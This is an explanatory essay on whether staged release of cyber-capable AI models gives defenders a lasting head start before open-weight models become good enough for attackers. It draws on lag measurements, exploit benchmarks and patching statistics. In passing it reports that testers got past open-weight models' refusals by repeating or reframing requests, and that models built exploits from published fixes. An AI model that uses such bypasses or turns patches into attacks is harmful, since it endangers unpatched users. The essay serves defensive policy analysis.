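# When open-weight AI models become good enough for cyberattackers

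## Head starts, disclosed flaws and open-weight models

Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a machine, read private files on it or take it over. Security specialists call these mistakes vulnerabilities, or flaws. For decades, finding serious flaws and turning them into attacks took expertise that few people had. AI models gained much of that expertise during 2025 and 2026. Companies can use them to find and repair flaws in their own code, but criminals can also use them to search that code for a way in.

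Some AI developers have responded with staged release, giving a new model to selected defenders before, or instead of, the general public. This is meant to give defenders a head start, when they can use a capability that attackers cannot yet freely use. The head start is temporary because other developers build comparable models, and some publish theirs for anyone to download. Its value depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime, and fixing a flaw can take much longer than finding one.

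### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is a cryptography library: shared code that other programs build in, among other things to check that a website really belongs to the bank or shop whose name it carries. Billions of devices use it. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). In wolfSSL the model found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificates on which that check relies. Anthropic described the case in a progress report of May 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

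When it was discovered, this flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's maintainers didn't know about it and no fix existed. Knowing about a flaw is not enough to use it. The first evidence is usually a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program, but doesn't yet give control. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants, such as running commands or reading files. Mythos Preview produced an exploit for the wolfSSL flaw that could have supported a fake banking site with nothing visibly wrong with it. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, led only to a crash. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a remote attacker could have used it to crash OpenBSD machines repeatedly. This would be disruptive, but it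 wouldn't give the attacker control of the machines.

Next, someone at Anthropic or an outside security firm privately reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and reports the flaw to the maintainers. By convention, whoever found the flaw withholds the details for 90 days or, if a fix arrives sooner, until about 45 days after the fix. Meanwhile, the maintainers write the fix, usually called a patch. This took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The maintainers then release the patch, often with a public advisory that describes the flaw and gives its number in a shared catalogue, such as CVE-2026-5194 for the wolfSSL flaw.

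Once a flaw has been disclosed or fixed, it is called an n-day, where n is the number of days since it became public. It remains open on every system that lacks the fix. Attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the mistake was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, attribute a large share of real-world harm to n-days. Their best-known example is WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware outbreak, which struck 59 days after Microsoft issued the fix.

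The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching a given system. It exists even where updating is nearly automatic. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in the open, so a fix is visible in the source code before users have it. For the 18 Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues examined, the median wait from public code to finished release was 19 days, and users still had to restart the browser after that. On Windows, Microsoft's automatic patching service for organisations typically needs seven days to offer an update to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11. These are the quick cases; companies often take weeks or months to install a fix, and industrial controllers and medical devices may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window or for new firmware from the vendor. Fixes to a library such as wolfSSL need an extra step, because every manufacturer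 that builds the library into a product has to adopt the new version before the product's owner can install anything.

Defenders who use a head start to find and fix thousands of flaws also create thousands of n-days, which are publicly known flaws that attackers can still exploit on machines without the fix. Each published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw, and a machine remains exposed until it has the update.

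### What a developer gives up with the weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and customers send requests through an interface that the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, draws this distinction.

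Some open-weight models are far too large to run on a laptop. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it means buying or renting much more powerful hardware. Openness also has advantages, which AISI lists before the risks. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and keep using the same version even if the developer changes or withdraws it.

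That permanence is also the problem. The developer of a closed model can monitor what people ask, screen requests and answers with automatic filters called classifiers, ban accounts, tighten the safeguards when somebody finds a way round them, and withdraw the model. In 2026, for example, Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, became unavailable to customers after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access under export controls. Anthropic later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

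Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM series, conceded before it published GLM-5.3 that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI*. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. If Z.ai were ordered to take the model down, every existing copy would still work.

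Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard remains in downloaded copies, at least at first. AISI considers such training easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, but its testers seldom needed to reverse it. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their tasks, they repeated the request a few times and the model complied.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

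Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Participants were to use it to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source code, and to test their systems against simulated attacks. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

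Carlini and colleagues say the purpose is to let defenders start securing the most important systems before models with similar abilities become widely available. They expect models of this kind to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools did, but they worry about the transition.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Many of the new participants work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. In the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The partners' fixes reach the many people who run their software, but organisations outside the programme could not use the model to check their own systems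 and could only wait for those fixes and install them.

In the first weeks, up to 22 May, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. In open-source projects, according to Anthropic, the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them at outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these, judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Maintainers had received reports of about 530 serious flaws and had fixed 75. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches quickly enough.

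The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, focused on that last step. He objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures whose details it would not release. Anthropic defended its patching record partly by saying that the 90-day window was still open and partly by admitting that maintainers were overloaded. Schneier also rejected the project's premise that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic partly agrees. In its progress report, it grants that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, and it claims an advantage for Mythos Preview in finding the most sophisticated ones and in building exploits. If that is right, the head start was mainly in exploitation, since anyone with an ordinary model could already do a fair amount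 of the searching.

OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 for general use in April 2026, with safeguards that it loosened for people it had vetted. On 7 May it began a limited preview of a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The wider programme, Daybreak, followed the same month. According to CyberScoop, it launched with three levels: standard GPT-5.5 for ordinary business and programming work; GPT-5.5 with "Trusted Access" for security professionals doing defensive jobs such as analysing malicious software or checking patches; and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work under controlled conditions. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026) reported that trusted defenders got an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber in late June.

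AISI counts GPT-5.5 together with Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has measured. That jump led Anthropic to rely on keeping Mythos Preview from most people to preserve its head start, whereas OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards.

Daybreak also put money and labour into repairs. OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, according to its *Daybreak* page. Patch the Planet, a companion project with the security firm Trail of Bits, had reviewed 41 open-source projects and identified 858 issues, and maintainers had accepted 143 fixes. As in Glasswing, there were fewer fixes than findings, but the drop was less steep, perhaps because Patch the Planet supplies finished patches along with its findings.

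Neither company presented its lead as lasting. In April Anthropic wrote that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. In June it said it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, possibly without safeguards against misuse. The Daybreak page contains no comparable forecast. In mid-2026 AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, and it treats that interval as time for defenders to prepare.

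By October Anthropic had merged Glasswing into the larger Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's newest Mythos models remained restricted.

### The models and their dates

Six models matter most in determining how long the head start lasted. The two Opus models show what the general public could buy from Anthropic before Mythos Preview existed.

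| Model | Developer | Access | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed, on general sale | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed, on general sale | February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed, selected defenders only | 7 April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 16 June 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | Announced 14 August 2026, weights about two weeks later |
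| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Launched 23 October 2026, weights out by 5 November |

The dates for the Opus models come from AISI. The date for GLM-5.2 comes from *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Z.ai also briefly staged its release of GLM-5.3, giving the model to selected security partners and withholding the weights while it tested the model. The two-week delay was shorter than the median wait for a Firefox fix to reach a release. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with the standing registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

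Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights.

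GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Glasswing began and about three months after Anthropic had forecast a wait of at least six months. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing had given defenders a head start over attackers without similarly capable models, and that such models "have now arrived". Yet Z.ai's tests put GLM-5.3 behind the best American models at building exploits, and Anthropic's vetted partners had by then moved on to stronger versions of Mythos. Whether the head start had ended therefore depends on how it is measured. Defenders still had the stronger models, but by August, or even by June with GLM-5.2, attackers may already have had a model good enough to break in somewhere.

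## Being good enough versus catching up with the frontier

People who say that a head start is over can mean one of two things. They may mean that open-weight models have caught up, meaning that anyone can download a model about as capable as the one the developer held back. Or they may mean that open-weight models have become good enough for an attacker with a particular aim, who can download one that can achieve it even if it ranks well below the best.

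By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was good enough for at least one kind of attack, although it had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview, a model that was by then six months old. GLM-5.3 scored 160 and Mythos Preview 165 on a hacking index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Yet Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had used GLM-5.3 to turn newly published fixes into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between mid-September and late October. GLM-5.3 was therefore already good enough for an attacker who wanted files from a Firefox user's computer.

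### How far behind open-weight models are

Catching up with the frontier is easier to date than becoming good enough for attackers, because it requires only test scores and release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) takes an open-weight model released on date D with score S, finds the earliest date T on which any closed model scored S or higher, and defines the lag as D − T. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on a general index of AI ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier.

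The lag between open-weight and closed models is measured in time, so it can be short even when the difference in ability is large. When GLM-5.2 reached 51, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. Just after closed models make a big jump, an open-weight model may be only a few months behind and still unable to do most of what the jump made possible.

AISI published the most careful public measurement for hacking in July 2026. It used 70 tasks, each testing a narrow skill such as finding flaws, attacking websites, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorted the tasks by how much experience a person would normally need to do them. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst; 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience; 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years;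 and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These gaps are smaller than the lag of six to ten months that AISI's internal tests had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The upper end of AISI's new range, seven months, comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI has few of these networks and treats the comparison as weaker evidence.

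These figures are uncertain. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. The expert tasks also test the skills in which the newest closed models stand out, but there are only eight of them, so solving or failing one moves a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on different benchmarks and also found its hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On CAISI's scale, a model's odds of solving a task increase tenfold with every 400 points. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1).

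Although GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by only four months, it scored far lower on individual tests. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, together with the patch for each. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, with marks for each stage between triggering the flaw and taking full control. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the marks, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. On a collection of hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%. Which model counts as the frontier therefore depends on the test, since GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview at building exploits but slightly ahead of it at puzzles.

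Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. GLM-5.3's score of 160 falls between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months. This is longer than AISI's figure of four months, partly because Mantell and Stewart count back from October, when they were writing, whereas AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. By AISI's method, the lag between GPT-5.4 in March and GLM-5.3 in August is roughly five months. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

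Measurements disagree about whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. On Epoch AI's general index they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, which is less than Barry's figure for hacking. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2: four months behind in hacking, but six months behind overall, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The newest general estimate comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind. (Attackers can download whichever model is best, so a second open-weight model that trails by more doesn't lengthen the lag.)

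Nobody can therefore say to within a month how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking, but four and six months are reasonable low and high values to use in calculations.

### What "good enough" means

A sufficiency threshold is the lowest level of AI ability that lets a given kind of attacker reach a given goal at a cost worth paying. There are many such thresholds because attackers, goals and acceptable costs vary.

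Whether a model is good enough depends mostly on the attacker's goal. A criminal gang that wants to extort money from any company can use a weaker model, because it can give up on companies that resist and move to the next. A spy agency that wants the email of one particular ministry has to get past whatever defenses that ministry has installed.

The threshold depends on the attacker, because people can supply what a model lacks. An experienced intruder may want help with a single step, such as writing an exploit, and do everything else by hand. A novice needs the model to do nearly all of the work, so the threshold for the same goal is higher. A good harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts) also makes up for some of the model's weaknesses. If somebody publishes a better harness, models that people downloaded months earlier may cross a threshold without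 any change to their weights.

Cost is easy to overlook. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on preparation and trials, then about $1,000 on computing for each successful attack on a Firefox version. An attacker who wants a single victim's passwords might not think that worthwhile, but one who can reuse the setup against every Firefox user who visits a popular page might.

Developers and government testers, including Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic and the staff of AISI, have mostly written about open-weight models catching up with the frontier. But by May 2026, soon after Project Glasswing began, at least one commentator on Mythos Preview had argued that an open-weight model becomes dangerous once it is good enough for serious attacks, which could happen long before it matches the frontier.

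An open-weight model will usually be good enough for a job that Mythos Preview can do before it catches up with Mythos Preview overall. If ability were a single quantity, it would always be good enough by the time it caught up, because models equal to Mythos Preview could do all the same jobs and weaker models could do the easier ones. But an index averages over many skills, so an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview's overall score by being better at puzzles and still fall short at exploits, as GPT-5.5 did. An attacker who needed those exploits would have to wait longer than the index suggests.

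### How long a head start lasts

The time between the two dates can be estimated with a subtraction. Suppose a developer gives a new model to selected defenders on some date. Suppose also that an attacker has a certain need, and that the first closed model able to meet it came out m months before that date. If open-weight models trail closed ones by L months, an open-weight model able to meet the need arrives L months after that first closed model. Measured from the staged release, that is L − m months later. So the head start against this need lasts

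L − m months,

or no time at all if m is as large as L or larger, because an open-weight model that meets the need is already out.

Applied to April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, and counting in whole months, the subtraction gives these results:

| The need was first met by | m | Head start if L = 6 | Head start if L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0 | 6 months | 4 months |
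| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 | 4 months | 2 months |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 | 1 month | none |
| A closed model of August 2025 | 8 | none | none |

The lag that AISI and Epoch AI report is thus the longest head start that a staged release can give defenders. They get the full head start only against attackers whose needs no earlier closed model could meet. They had about a month to prepare for anything that Opus 4.5 could already do. If the true lag was four months, they had no head start on those capabilities, because open-weight models would have reached Opus 4.5's level in about March, before Glasswing began.

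The subtraction also shows how sensitive the lower rows are to L. If L is four months instead of six, defenders lose a third of their head start against attackers whose needs only Mythos Preview could meet, and all of it against attackers whose needs Opus 4.5 could meet.

The release of Mythos Preview gave defenders no head start against needs that the model could not meet, since neither side had the ability. The head start for such a need begins when a later closed model first meets it, and lasts up to L months from that model's release. A developer that keeps giving defenders stronger models creates new head starts but doesn't extend the old ones.

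For needs first met by Mythos Preview, the table puts the end between early August and early October 2026. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out in late August. Fasano and colleagues consider both models strongly capable of building complete exploits on their own. If that is right, the lag for this ability was a little under five months.

Using a single lag for every task is a simplification, as AISI and CAISI's joint tests of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, show. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. On ExploitBench, however, the best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target, for an average of 20 of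 the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. A defender who used one value of L for both tasks would have misjudged the lag for at least one of them.

The lag may also be longer just after a jump. AISI warned in July that its four-month estimate described how quickly open-weight models had reached the level of February 2026, not how quickly they would match the larger advances made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's scores give that warning some support. On 23 October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, the best open-weight model in the index still scored lower than Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out shortly afterwards, and based on early benchmark results, Ament and colleagues thought it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

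Finally, it isn't always obvious when a model "first meets" a need. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, would make a poor product, but it might satisfy an attacker who has plenty of targets and little to lose from a failed attempt. An attacker who gets only one try before the defenders notice would want a far more reliable model. For the first attacker, m is larger, because an earlier and less reliable closed model would already have been enough, and so the head start is shorter.

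### The argument in four premises

The subtraction tells us when an open-weight model reaches a given threshold. The case for treating that moment as the end of the head start rests on four premises:

1. Attackers have goals. They want a model that achieves the goal, whatever its rank.
2. Many of these goals require less ability than the frontier model has.
3. Attackers can use open-weight models to pursue them.
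4. Fixes don't reach all the targets before such a model is available.

If all four are true, the head start for those goals ends when an open-weight model crosses the threshold, which may be well before any open-weight model matches the one the developer held back.

Attackers usually care about whether a model is good enough for their goals rather than how it ranks, but rank matters when they are racing defenders. Suppose a spy agency wants an unknown flaw that it can use quietly for a year. If defenders search the same code with a better model, they may find and fix the flaw first, so the agency's model has to keep up with theirs. Rank also matters when a company uses a frontier model to watch its network for intruders. Many targets involve no such race, though. For example, a server that nobody has updated in months doesn't become harder to attack because a better model exists elsewhere.

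The argument depends mostly on the claim that many goals need less than the frontier. The best evidence is the record of real intrusions, which shows what has been enough in practice. Laboratory tests can at least show that some targets require more capable models than others. Ament and colleagues failed when they tried the kind of attack that had worked on Firefox against Chrome, with the same model and a similar budget of around $100,000. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. So in the autumn of 2026, a widely available model was good enough to attack Firefox but had not been shown to be good enough to attack Chrome.

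Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has challenged this argument by asking where the damage is if GLM-5.3 is good enough. In early October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, but that little had visibly changed in the more than a month since its weights were released. Lambert inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, with more incidents but no sudden change in the scale of the risk.

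A wave of serious flaw disclosures followed that month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) answers roughly "not yet". Lambert largely stands by the earlier view but admits to being nervous about it and has doubts about the word "fine". The post's most useful point is that the Firefox exploit works only when somebody visits the attacker's page, so after building it, the attacker still has to put the page online and get victims to open it.

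This is a good reason to be careful about what a test has shown. The threshold for being good enough depends on the attacker's goal, and a model that can perform one step toward that goal hasn't necessarily reached the threshold. If the model would have to carry out the whole attack itself, a test of exploit-building makes the threshold look closer than it is. The test is much less misleading for established criminals, who already know how to set up web pages and lure people to them, and may well have lacked only the exploit. Lambert's argument also relies on the absence of visible harm after a few weeks, but victims often discover intrusions late, if at all.

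The main obstacle to attackers using open-weight models would be the models' own refusals, but in tests these have been easy to get around. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests, each with a stated criminal or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. When CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without that framing, allowing up to 300 steps on each, it never refused. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks in the joint tests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells those Claude models, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also suggest that open-weight models' safeguards are weak.

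Hardware is a smaller obstacle than the models' size suggests, because attackers can rent access to open-weight models by the request from hosting companies. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 this way and described their work as a security exercise. No provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked their requests. A provider could in principle have noticed and cut them off, a risk that someone running a private copy wouldn't face.

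Whether fixes arrive in time depends more on the target than on the model. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest successful attempt on Firefox took 12 hours, which leaves several days in which an attack could work. Some medical devices and industrial controllers wait months for an update. But the operator of an online service can install a fix once, on its own servers, and protect every customer the same day. If it does so before an open-weight model crosses the threshold, attackers with that model will be too late to use the flaw.

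None of the four premises holds everywhere, so the argument applies only to goals and targets for which all four are true: nobody is racing the attacker, a model below the frontier can do the job, refusals don't hinder the attacker, and the fix has not arrived yet.

### Flaws that only the frontier can find

Supporters of staged release can reasonably reply that Glasswing was meant to find and fix the zero-days that only a frontier model can find, before anyone else had such a model. It was never meant to protect neglected machines from mediocre tools. On this view, an open-weight model that ranks below Mythos Preview can't find those zero-days. It may be good enough to break into many poorly maintained servers, but those servers were in danger before Glasswing began, and the head start that Anthropic set out to create remains.

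This reply is correct for the flaws it describes. If no earlier model could find a flaw, m is zero and defenders have the full L months to look for it. The benefit also outlasts the head start, because once a machine is fixed, no later model can use that flaw on it. On this view, Glasswing should be judged by how many flaws defenders removed from working systems before attackers could have found them, and an open-weight model's ability to do easier things doesn't affect that count.

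Even when only frontier models can find a flaw, attackers with weaker models may be able to exploit it once the maintainers publish a fix. They no longer have to find the flaw themselves, and many flaws are easier to exploit than to find.

In an invented but ordinary case, Mythos Preview finds a flaw in April that no other model could have found. The maintainers publish a fix in June, and most users install it within weeks, but some hospitals take until December. The weights of GLM-5.3 come out in late August, and suppose that this model can build an exploit from the published fix. Attackers can then use the flaw against those hospitals until they install the fix, even though defenders are still ahead in the ability to find flaws.

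The defenders still had good reason to fix the flaw. If they had left it alone, a stronger open-weight model might have found it in 2027, when no fix would have been available. Fixing it in June protected most users permanently and exposed a minority for a few months. But a weaker model can end part of the head start, and how much it ends depends on how quickly people install updates.

It's also hard to say which flaws only frontier models can find. Anthropic concedes that ordinary models find plenty of flaws too, and in the Firefox experiments an open-weight model that scored lower than Mythos Preview built an attack that used a zero-day. Every successful attack on the most recent versions of Firefox combined a flaw that Mozilla had already fixed in its public code with a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla patched the second flaw on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported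 it.

The reply holds only for the head start against attackers who must find a deeply hidden flaw themselves. Each threshold has its own head start, and there are separate ones against attackers who can start from a published fix and those who need only a badly maintained network. Some head starts had run out before April 2026, some ended during the summer and autumn, and others had barely begun by the end of the year. In December, for example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards switched off, had broken into a better-protected simulated network that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never had. If the lag at that level is also four to six months, defenders have that long from the release of GPT-6 Astra before an open-weight model can do the same.

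## What attackers need, judged by the intrusions that succeed

Records of past intrusions are the best check on the claim that many attackers need less than a frontier model. Two large collections of cases came out in the first half of 2026. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, most of them between November 2024 and October 2025, and counts a case as a breach only if someone is confirmed to have obtained data without permission. *M-Trends 2026* covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated during 2025. Nearly all of these cases began before Claude Opus 4.5 went on sale in November 2025, so they show what was enough for attackers to succeed with weaker models or none.

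### How intrusions begin

Both collections put exploited flaws first, at just under a third of the cases in which investigators could tell how the intruder got in.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Deceiving somebody | 22% | 17% |
| Using a stolen password | 13% | 9% |
| Taking over another intruder's access | not listed | 10% |

Deception here covers phishing messages and live conversations, such as a call to the help desk from someone posing as an employee who needs a new password. Most of the other cases involved routes such as malicious insiders, booby-trapped websites and compromised suppliers.

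These shares depend a good deal on whose cases one counts. *A puppet made me cry and all I got was this t-shirt* reports phishing in 40% of the incidents that Talos, Cisco's security research group, handled in 2025. IBM attributed 40% of its incidents to exploited flaws, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). The table also understates the importance of passwords, because it records only the first step of each intrusion. Intruders used stolen or misused credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied.

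So in roughly two-thirds of these intrusions, the attacker didn't rely on skill at building exploits to get in, although when a group took over someone else's access, that access may have come from an exploit. But the share of intrusions that start with a flaw is growing. In Verizon's data, it was 20% a year earlier.

### Old flaws and slow repairs

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It added 245 in 2025, and 94 of those had been public since 2024 or earlier (SecurityWeek, 2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, keeps a longer list. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 884 flaws for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in 2025. For about 29% of them, that evidence dated from the day the flaw was published or earlier. The other 71% were public before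 the first evidence of exploitation. Of the 884, 320 had been public for more than a year and 111 for more than four, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

Even the 29% probably overstates the share of zero-days. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that vendors had described some of these flaws in public advisories before a catalogue entry existed. Google counts only flaws that attackers used before a fix was public. By that stricter definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

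A count of flaws doesn't show how much damage a single zero-day can do, though. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025 all began as zero-days in widely used business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before SAP issued a fix in April. Mandiant's colleagues at Google then saw six more groups use it, several of them suspected Chinese espionage groups. Those six needed only a working exploit and organisations that had not yet installed the fix.

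There were many such organisations. Verizon studied more than 13,000 and found that the median time to completely fix a flaw from CISA's catalogue was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The organisations completely fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws found on their systems, down from 38%.

Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a much shorter median of nine days from detection to repair. Abbasi works at Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. The two figures are compatible because Qualys measures the time to fix each instance of a flaw, whereas Verizon's 43 days is the time an organisation takes to fix every instance. An intruder needs only one unpatched machine, so the longer figure is the better measure of exposure. After four weeks, 35% of instances were still open, and about 9% showed no sign of being fixed soon. Defenders hadn't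 slowed down, but the number of instances they had to handle grew from 69 million in 2022 to 527 million in 2025.

All of these figures include machines deep inside a company's network. Internet-facing systems such as firewalls and VPN gateways (which let staff connect from outside) matter more for a first break-in, and owners are often slow to patch those too. Tenable (2025), a security company, examined 17 flaws in such devices and found that fixes often lagged by months. Some equipment will never get a fix because its maker no longer supports it. Verizon's scans found between 45,000 and 50,000 unsupported wireless modems with a management page open to the internet. Companies often installed modems like these to connect sensors at remote sites, and replacing them is hard.

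### Why attackers use so few flaws

Attackers are selective about which flaws they use. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* (2026) reports that the industry catalogued 48,196 new flaws in 2025, and VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had used about 1% of them by the end of the year.

One estimate compares the about 240 flaws added to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 with only the some 4,000 rated critical, a ratio of 1 to 17. On this account, attackers' limited time explains most of the gap. If that's right, an AI model that supplies the missing labour could let attackers exploit thousands more flaws.

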